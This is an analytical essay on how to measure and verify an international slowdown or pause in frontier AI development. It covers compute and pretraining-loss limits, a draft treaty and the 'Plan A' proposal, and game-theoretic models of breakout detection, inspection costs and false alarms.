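Effective computing power is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year, which means efficiency triples. Suppose the number of operations also quadruples each year. Effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year, or about 3.6 doublings. If an agreement held the number of operations constant, effective computing power would still triple each year, or about 1.6 doublings, so the agreement would remove only a little over half of the yearly doublings.

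The effect would be larger if better methods come mostly from large experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and find that the length of task AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Halving the growth rate of computing power would then lengthen a doubling time for task length from 3.6 months to 7.2. However, their model rules out a runaway in which software improves itself without more chips, one of the main dangers a slowdown is meant to prevent.

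A limit on the number of operations in each training run restricts new models but lets people keep using old ones. Developers can estimate that number before they start, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability, but they use computing power as an available proxy.

The proxy becomes less reliable as methods improve. If A keeps tripling every year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take 10²² in about four years and two months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Developers can put more computing power into running a finished model too, which a limit on training would not restrict. Effort could shift there, as it shifted from battleships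 to cruisers after 1922.

### Research, tests and use

Research has no natural unit to count. Scher and colleagues expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance general-purpose AI, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, employment records and whistleblower programmes. Limiting research slows the growth of A, which limits on chips don't restrict.

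But counting researchers is less useful now that AI does part of the work. A country could do more research with the same people by running more AI agents, so a limit on research also requires some control over how people use existing models.

Tested capability is the closest of these quantities to what governments fear. A ceiling on it covers every route to a more capable model, including more chips and better methods. But testers can measure a system only once it exists, and by then its developer may already have broken the limit. They also have to agree on which tests to use, and DeepSeek and CAISI did not. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the best-known chart of AI progress might soon be obsolete. Long tasks are slow and expensive to grade, so measured ability can diverge from real ability.

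Deployment, meaning the release and use of finished models, is easy to observe when a company sells to the public. But limiting deployment does not limit the other quantities, because a company can keep a model private and use it in its own research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the resulting unreleased capability an overhang. If the limit ends suddenly, the public may get several advances at once.

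A limit on spending would also lose force quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a government halved the budget for running models, it would take a little over three months for the smaller budget to buy as many answers of the same quality as the original one did. This estimate covers the cost of using AI, so it is not directly comparable with the threefold yearly fall in the operations needed for training.

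AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead suggests enforcing a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing power to run models, which would leave none for training better ones.

An agreement could combine several of these quantities. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the properties of a training run, test results, a model's uses and the amount of computing power among the claims a verification system might check.

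### Counting how well a model predicts

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts before the second stage:

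loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of pieces of text in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a better model has a lower loss.

Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes one reply that this would be much better than counting computing power alone, because much of the recent speed-up seems to come from efficiency. In terms of the earlier formula, loss reflects both C and A.

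It leaves out reinforcement learning, however. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic by publishing its own loss curve and explaining the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. These are some of Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models, which appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
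|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.90 would have allowed o3 and prohibited GPT-4.5, although o3 was more capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. oaoage reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The companies also measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the loss curves fall but not the loss levels.

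Larsen and colleagues think a neutral body could fairly easily make a shared test. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Rivals could steal those methods, or a company could use them all as soon as the limit ended. They also find it plausible that current models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary limit provides more time and companies could add other limits to it later.

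### Can a law limit speed?

The draft SAFE AI Act, one of three major AI proposals in the US Congress in December 2026, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Officials would then need a measure of speed. The available measures disagree about when AI progress accelerated and by how much:

| Measure | Change in speed | When |
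|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of capabilities | 1.9 times as fast | April 2024 |
| METR's task length | 1.4 times as fast | October 2024 |
| An index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks | No change | – |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 times as fast | February 2026 |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The third comes from its *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which suggests that WeirdML may show no change because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The last figure comes from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of OpenAI's data. Loss was falling by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

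METR's measure of task length showed much less acceleration in the same month. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the longest tasks public models could complete with a 50 per cent success rate had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. Task length therefore doubled every 4.2 months on average, and the latest pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, is only about 17 per cent faster.

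Suppose a regulator ordered developers to go no faster than before. If it measured loss, developers could lower it by 0.022 a year and would reach that limit in 51 days. If it measured task length against the average since March 2025, they would be allowed 2.9 doublings a year and would reach that limit in a little over ten months. Part of the difference comes from the starting period, because the average for task length already includes much of the recent growth. METR's newest tasks are also harder than its old ones. But a regulator would also have to choose a starting period and a set of tasks.

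Both measures can be accurate, because OpenAI's loss covers the first stage of training at one company, while METR tests finished models from several. Equal falls in loss may also add different amounts to the length of tasks models can complete.

Even on one measure, equal steps may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A limit on doublings per year would therefore be stricter at some points on the scale than at others.

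Growth rates are less sensitive than levels to some measurement errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks could move AI's task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every task length by the same amount cancels out when a regulator calculates growth. Under a 24-hour ceiling, the same uncertainty could put the true limit anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours.

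Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR currently measures, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double five times by then, a 32-fold increase.

### A halt with fixed thresholds

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a complete draft treaty to limit absolute capability. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely test for that ability, the draft treats unauthorised training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

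| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the main threshold Scher and colleagues chose was already below the frontier in 2025. The naval powers did the same in 1922, setting limits below what they already had.

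Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would take two years to reach 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to register and consolidate their clusters. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked the chips, though the two lead powers could cap annual production.

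The draft also bans research on better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. People could still run existing models and, within the limits on training, develop specialised AI for purposes such as medicine. Exceptions could allow larger training runs for uses that the treaty's technical body considered safe.

That body could propose changes to the thresholds, and its head could impose urgent changes for 30 days. After that, a council would have to approve the changes, and its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Either country could block a permanent tightening even if better methods had made the old threshold too loose. The vetoes make it easier for both countries to join, but they are poorly suited to a limit that may need to fall every year.

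The plan from Scher and colleagues would stop the United States from extending its technological lead but would preserve part of it, even though they say the plan gives the lead up. The country with the best existing model could keep using it, while its rival could not train a new one at the same scale. The United States would also have far more computing power on which to run its models. China could reasonably object that a treaty to limit absolute capability also froze relative positions in America's favour.

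The draft would restrict research and require inspections and the tracking of chips and researchers, which has prompted concern about government power. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider it smaller than the danger that a few people will control superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that regulators can leave ordinary devices alone. The largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, and it still used specialised chips.

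Developments since the draft was written have weakened one of its assumptions more than this objection has. Scher and colleagues thought the treaty could concentrate on training because the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. They warned that a treaty delayed until models were more capable would also have to control their use, which would be harder to verify. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that models are already that capable.

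### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its own proposal in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the terms. They differ from the draft treaty in several ways:

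| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared sites | Nearly all chips in sites that both countries audit |
| Training | Fixed limits on operations | Allowed below a rising ceiling on capability |
| Research | Bans on general advances | Open to everyone |
| AI-driven economic growth | No general limit | Confined to monitored zones |
| Changing the limits | The United States and China each have a veto | Both raise the ceiling together |

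Plan A starts with joint control over the supply of new chips. The two countries would then use sales records and other evidence to find existing chips, and the project estimates that they could locate about 98.5 per cent. The technology to monitor what the chips were doing would take another one or two years to prepare.

Companies would keep training and selling models. In the early 2030s both governments would raise the ceiling quickly, at the same time and by the same amount, and people in every country could use the resulting AI. In the mid-2030s the governments would stop raising it when AI roughly matched the most brilliant humans, then spend about ten years using those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

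The plan therefore limits both the level of AI capability and its growth. It also covers AI-driven economic growth, because a tie in AI models would do little to reassure China if its economy fell far behind America's. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. If the two economies started at the same size, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years.

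Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, whereas Plan A treats going too slowly as a danger, as well as going too fast. Treaties can collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. Hidden chips also become more useful as methods improve. If efficiency kept tripling every year, in a decade today's best models would need about 1/59,000 of the computing power they need now. Plan A includes measures to slow that progress, but its supporters don't expect to stop it.

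Critics disagree most about research. Under Plan A, anyone could see almost everything that an AI researcher sees and run the same experiments, although the finished models would stay secure. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, whose author works at METR, argues that this would make rules almost trivial to check, because rival scientists could see a violation and report it. This transparency would also wipe out valuable trade secrets and a large part of the United States' lead. Plan A's limits on computing power would probably shrink that lead further.

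In an online debate with the AI Futures Project, one critic objected that researchers might discover and publish a method for producing superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. The project replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that it was open to them if there were political will and a way to reduce the drawbacks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could secretly use it.

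A contributor to the scenario preferred Plan A*, a version that would slow progress mainly by restricting the supply of computing power, and thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another participant estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, restricting chips would slow research too, and publishing results would carry less risk. But if one person with a good idea and a small computer can make the decisive advance, neither Plan A's audits nor the treaty's limits on training would limit it.

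## How quickly must a breach be detected for a slowdown to hold?

Both the draft treaty and Plan A rely on each country noticing in time if the other breaks the rules. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party to an agreement, and the response window is the time from the start of a breakout until it is too late to respond. If detection takes longer than the response window, inspectors may prove a breach only after it is too late to counter it.

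At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei cautioning that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", and work out when two firms would stop without one.

### Two firms that stop for good

Each firm's technology advances at the same steady speed until the firm stops, after which it cannot restart. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Once both stop, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built. Unlike in the earlier patent races, the question is how far the leading technology advances before both firms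 stop.

If another month of progress would raise all of a firm's future profits by 2 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of losing them, the firm will continue. If that chance is 3 per cent, it would rather stop, provided its rival does too.

When each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, every equilibrium ends between two points. The nearer is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the start. The further is where it would stop if its rival were level with it and about to stop. Suppose the prize a firm competes for grows at 30 per cent for each year of its own progress, and a firm that starts to pull away from a level rival increases its share at a rate of 50 per cent. The risk of disaster starts at 20 per cent a year and itself grows at 40 per cent a year. The further point is then

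(1/0.4) × ln[(0.3 + 0.5)/0.2] = 3.5 years of progress

and the nearer one is 1.9 years. If the two firms always split the prize equally, they would stop after only 1.0.

Neither firm goes beyond the further point, because a firm racing alone there would rather stop. Its rival knows this, so the rival can stop first without fear of being left behind.

That reasoning fails if news travels slowly. A firm that stops is exposed until its rival notices, since the rival keeps gaining on it and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh let the news arrive after a random delay and work through an example with constant rates. Racing increases a firm's profit at rate α, its rival's progress reduces it at rate β, the firm discounts the future at rate r, and disaster arrives at rate λ while anyone is racing. Stopping first pays if the average delay is shorter than

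(λ − α + β)/(rα)

With α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and λ = 1, all per year, the longest tolerable delay is 0.75/0.05 = 15 years. A delay this long is tolerable only because the race is so dangerous. A hazard rate of 1 means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year, so racing for ever is worth about 1.2 times a firm's present annual profit, while a safe joint stop is worth ten times that profit. At the 15-year limit, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing before disaster, but that is enough to make stopping first as good as racing. If λ is 0.6, the longest tolerable delay falls to seven years, so a more dangerous technology can make cooperation easier.

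If delays are longer than this, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, though not the only one. If they are shorter, both firms eventually stop, but they overshoot because each would like the other to stop first. When delays are short enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

### When each firm doubts the other

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop once it saw the firm stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust is the probability that the rival is not of this type.

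Two firms can cooperate in two ways. They can stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow. With the same constant rates as before, each way needs a minimum of trust:

| Average detection delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 7 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 1.7 years | 9 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 1 year | 12 per cent | 11 per cent |
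| 6 months | 18 per cent | 8 per cent |

Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it makes stopping together harder. A firm that has promised to stop on an agreed date can keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. The faster that proof arrives, the less the firm loses by waiting for it, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

When stopping together needs less trust than stopping first, as in the first two rows, the thresholds create three zones. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With medium trust, the firms may stop together or race for ever. With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile, which limits the chance that two reasonable firms race for ever. If the delay is 1.7 years and trust is 50 per cent, that chance is at most about 3 per cent.

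More transparency can therefore make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. If trust is just over 8 per cent, the firms can stop together when the detection delay is 3.3 years. Cutting the delay to 1.7 years, or to one, rules out both stopping together and stopping first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls to about half a year. The required trust is so low throughout because the assumed risk of disaster is so high, so the pattern matters more than the percentages. It suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could undermine an agreement to stop on the same day unless it came with a penalty for stopping late.

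Two assumptions limit how far this applies to AI. The first is that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk from existing systems persisted, the growth of the risk, rather than its level, would restrain firms, and firms already facing severe risk would have less to protect. The second is that nobody can restart. But a laboratory that pauses keeps its chips and staff, so it could resume, and the threat to do so could either prolong a race or help hold back a rival.

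### Progress that nobody outside can see

In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research raises the level of capability that is safe, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the safe level. Pacing means advancing no faster than the safe level rises.

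Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, and a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20 per cent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 per cent. Both firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year. If being above the safe level carries a constant risk of less than 5 per cent a year, the firms will not keep pacing for ever. Between 5 and 10 per cent, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above 10 per cent, pacing is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer an equilibrium for each firm to race whatever its rival does.

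These results assume that each firm sees the other's real capability. In practice a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag before a new model becomes public and starts to generate profit and risk. A firm that breaks the pace can race unseen for the whole lag, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lead that the rival cannot close. With the same rates, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

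| Annual risk above the safe level | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5 per cent | None |
| 6 per cent | 10 months |
| 8 per cent | 3.5 years |
| 9 per cent | 6.1 years |
| 10 per cent or more | Any |

A difference of a few percentage points in the risk changes the longest acceptable detection lag from months to years, and nobody can yet estimate the risk from advanced AI that precisely. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by placing an outside evaluator inside the company, such as METR, which has already used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models are improving. But an evaluator in an American company would not tell American officials anything about the lag at a Chinese laboratory.

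### A pause that gets harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies two countries that have agreed to pause, one of them six months ahead. The follower advances partly by its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader halts, there is less and less left to learn, so catching up takes longer than six months. In a simplified version with constant speeds,

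catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning, and u is the ratio of that learning to its own research when the leader halts. If δ is 0.133 and u is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months. In Gan's full model, in which progress accelerates, it also needs 12, and about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from learning.

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A country that breaks the agreement later therefore starts from the same capability but has more chips. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

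Whether the agreement survives depends on what each country gains. Gan gives mutual restraint a value of 2.5 to each, a successful breakout 3.2, a race between both 1.0, and waiting while the other advances 0.6. A country that gets caught falls back to the race. If the chance of being caught in time is q, breaking out is no better than complying when

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5

so q must be at least 32 per cent. Inspectors make findings at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when m is 0.383/w. Halving the time available therefore doubles the monitoring required.

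Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint over racing. Setting 27 × 0.383/w equal to 1.5 gives a critical time of 6.89 months:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from restraint | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
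| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

Catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but neither country would choose to bear the burden this would impose.

A fixed standard for inspectors would fail for the same reason. If they always took ten months to find and confirm a breach, they would report it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but if it began at month 12, they would report it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

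Deterring a breakout is also much easier than preventing one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that tried anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring at the start, and each country would give up 5.2 to gain 1.5.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
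|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's own breakout time also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

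In the model, a proposed 36-month pause effectively ends at 31.8 months, because a breakout begun after that would not succeed before the scheduled restart.

Matched safety research helps by making restraint more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the global risk of catastrophe after a 36-month pause falls by 32 per cent if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying that reduction to the 10 per cent risk assumed in the game raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out becomes less tempting and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so the critical time falls from 6.89 months to 5.44. It still falls if verifying the research adds less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

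Gan chose illustrative values for the four outcomes and the cost of monitoring, and set the leader's own window at 12 months. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time follow estimates by the AI Futures Project. Some of these inputs strongly affect the result. For example, the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in December 2026 is about half of Gan's. If catch-up time were still twice the lag, it would be about six months, and the agreement could not start at the baseline cost.

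The game also assumes a less dangerous race than the simulation it accompanies. In the game, racing carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe and restraint 10 per cent. In the simulation, racing carries an 80 per cent risk and a 36-month pause 2.3 per cent. When Gan puts the simulation's risks into the game, a country that catches its rival breaking the agreement would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

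It is also unclear what a follower would gain by breaking out. In Gan's simulation, a follower that broke out at the start and met no response for 36 months would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead to do something important.

The conclusion that the window shrinks is more robust than the date, because it holds whenever a country's research capacity keeps growing while its AI does not advance. A limit on new chips is therefore valuable even during a pause in training. If the stock of chips were fixed, its growth would no longer shorten the catch-up time, although better methods still could. Both Plan A and the draft treaty allow for such a limit. A pause of several years would probably need one, or much cheaper monitoring.

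### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan treats monitoring as a financial cost to governments. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that cost negligible next to the cost of weapons. They think the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors learn more than whether the other side is cheating.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and another monitors it. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the bargain (the security requirement). Suppose deterrence needs a 32 per cent chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 25 per cent chance would also show the inspectors how to disable the other side's defences. No level of inspection then satisfies both requirements, even if both governments want the agreement.

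Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections could reveal only whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would reveal a breach immediately, so the victim would be no worse off than without a deal. This result depends on their assumption that monitoring is free.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. American analysts knew that Iraq had concealed programmes before, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them. Each side's caution was understandable, but together they contributed to the war of 2003.

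The same reasoning helps to explain which weapons the naval and Cold War powers managed to limit. Governments could count capital ships through espionage, without inspections. Between the wars, comprehensive arms limits would have needed inspections. France wanted them so that it could watch Germany, but Britain resisted them because they might reveal its military weaknesses. Most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor on its own. The two sides agreed to inspections when they thought these would reveal little beyond the weapons being limited, as with the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles.

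Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between detecting breaches and protecting secrets to be worst when a forbidden activity is small, quick, easily mistaken for a civilian one and close to other secrets. Training an AI model in a commercial data centre has several of these features. An inspector who could read the code and the model's weights would be well placed both to spot a breach and to steal the model. Counting chips or measuring a site's electricity use reveals less about the model, but also less about whether a breach has occurred.

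### One number for each side

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, each firm has a single level of capability, and in Gan's model each country has a single index. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state either arms or does not, although they point out that arming has many dimensions and that governments can limit each one differently.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a single number, a capability gap that combines computing power, research progress and national income. Two states each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of the superintelligence, which harms both states. The model has no period in which a breach could be detected, but it shows when a state would want to keep a pause at all.

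The required detection speed depends on the ratio of the harm from losing control to the benefit of winning safely, which Roussel and colleagues call C. Their formulas give three ranges for two evenly matched states, assuming the loser gets nothing and a racing state gains a moderate advantage over a pausing one. When C is below 0.76, both race. Between 0.76 and 2.16, each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 2.16, each pauses whatever the other does.

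If one state is far enough ahead to win 73 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the thresholds differ. At C = 1, the leader pauses even if its rival races, and the laggard races even if its rival pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion.

When capability has many dimensions, each side may sincerely believe that it is behind. If both states in this example put their own chance at 27 per cent, both race at C = 1, whatever each expects the other to do. If both thought they were ahead, both would pause. The two cases could involve the same forces and the same danger, and differ only in the weights each government uses. Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap to future work, but conjecture that it would make a pause more stable. That may be right when both states are unsure of the gap, but not when each is convinced that it trails.

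### Watching several dimensions

None of these models shows what monitoring costs when a country can break out in more than one way. The calculations below are an illustration and do not come from any of them.

Suppose deterring a cheat requires a 25 per cent chance of detection. If the race has eight axes instead of one, inspectors must reach 25 per cent on every axis, because a cheat will choose the one they watch least. If each axis takes the same effort to monitor, the agreement needs eight times as much monitoring. Spreading the monitoring needed for one axis evenly over all eight would give only about a 3.5 per cent chance of detection on each.

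Inspecting at random does not avoid this. If inspectors choose one of the eight axes at random and examine it perfectly, they have a 12.5 per cent chance of detecting a breach on any given axis. To reach 25 per cent, they must examine two axes at a time. That is again eight times the effort needed if there were only one axis, which they could inspect a quarter of the time for the same chance of detection.

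In general, for axis k, let ηₖ be the price of monitoring, ξₖ the temptation to break out and wₖ the time available to catch a breach. Gan's condition then becomes

Σ ηₖξₖ/wₖ ≤ gain from restraint

At Gan's baseline prices, watching one axis costs 0.86 at the start of the pause. Two axes with the same temptation and the same 12-month window would cost 1.72, more than the 1.5 either country will pay. An axis on which a breakout takes 24 months costs only 0.43 to watch, but one on which it takes three months costs 3.45, more than several of the slower axes combined.

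Inspectors may need to monitor far fewer axes than the rivals compare themselves on. They can ignore an axis if a secret lead there would not be worth the risk of getting caught. They also save effort if a breakout requires advances on several axes at once, because they then have several chances to catch the cheat. If it requires advances on all eight, a 3.5 per cent chance of detection on each gives a 25 per cent chance overall, for the same total effort as watching one.

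False alarms add a second cost. Suppose inspectors follow ten independent indicators, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any review. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 per cent

If every alarm ended the agreement, it would last two and a half reviews on average even if every country complied. Gan leaves out false findings, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors may miss cheating but never report cheating that didn't happen.

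To bring the overall chance of a false alarm back down to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to limit the chance for each indicator to about 0.5 per cent. They would then miss more real breaches. If readings follow a bell curve and a breach shifts one indicator's reading by two standard deviations, the chance that the indicator catches the breach falls from 64 to 29 per cent.

Inspectors could instead repeat the test after every alarm. If the second test is independent of the first, the chance of a false finding on any of the ten falls from 40 to about 2.5 per cent. But the inspectors would confirm only 41 per cent of real breaches, and the second test takes time. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in responding shortens the life of the agreement by about four months.

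### When one input is enough

These problems disappear if every serious breakout needs the same input and inspectors can measure it. Chips are the best candidate. In Gan's model, everything a laboratory does draws on the same stock of chips, so monitoring them covers every use. If all eight axes depend on large numbers of chips, inspectors have one monitoring task instead of eight, and a single count can replace ten indicators. If only six axes do, inspectors have three tasks, because they must monitor the other two axes separately.

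Chips also meet Coe and Vaynman's two requirements, because inspectors can count them without seeing the models that run on them. In this respect they resemble the capital ships of the 1920s.

But a monitoring failure is more serious when the input is shared, because a country that hid enough chips could advance on every axis at once, as the owner of infrastructure could in Kovenock and Roberson's theory. If that increased the value of a breakout in Gan's game from 3.2 to 4.5, deterrence would need more than twice the monitoring. Replacing eight monitoring tasks with one would still reduce the work, but by less than it first appeared.

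A country could use permitted chips for a forbidden purpose, so inspectors would need a way to check what the chips were doing as well as count them. Counting works least well against an advance that needs few chips, such as a new method that a small group could run on a cluster too small to find. Inspectors would then also have to watch researchers and software, where the evidence is harder to count and the secrets are more valuable.
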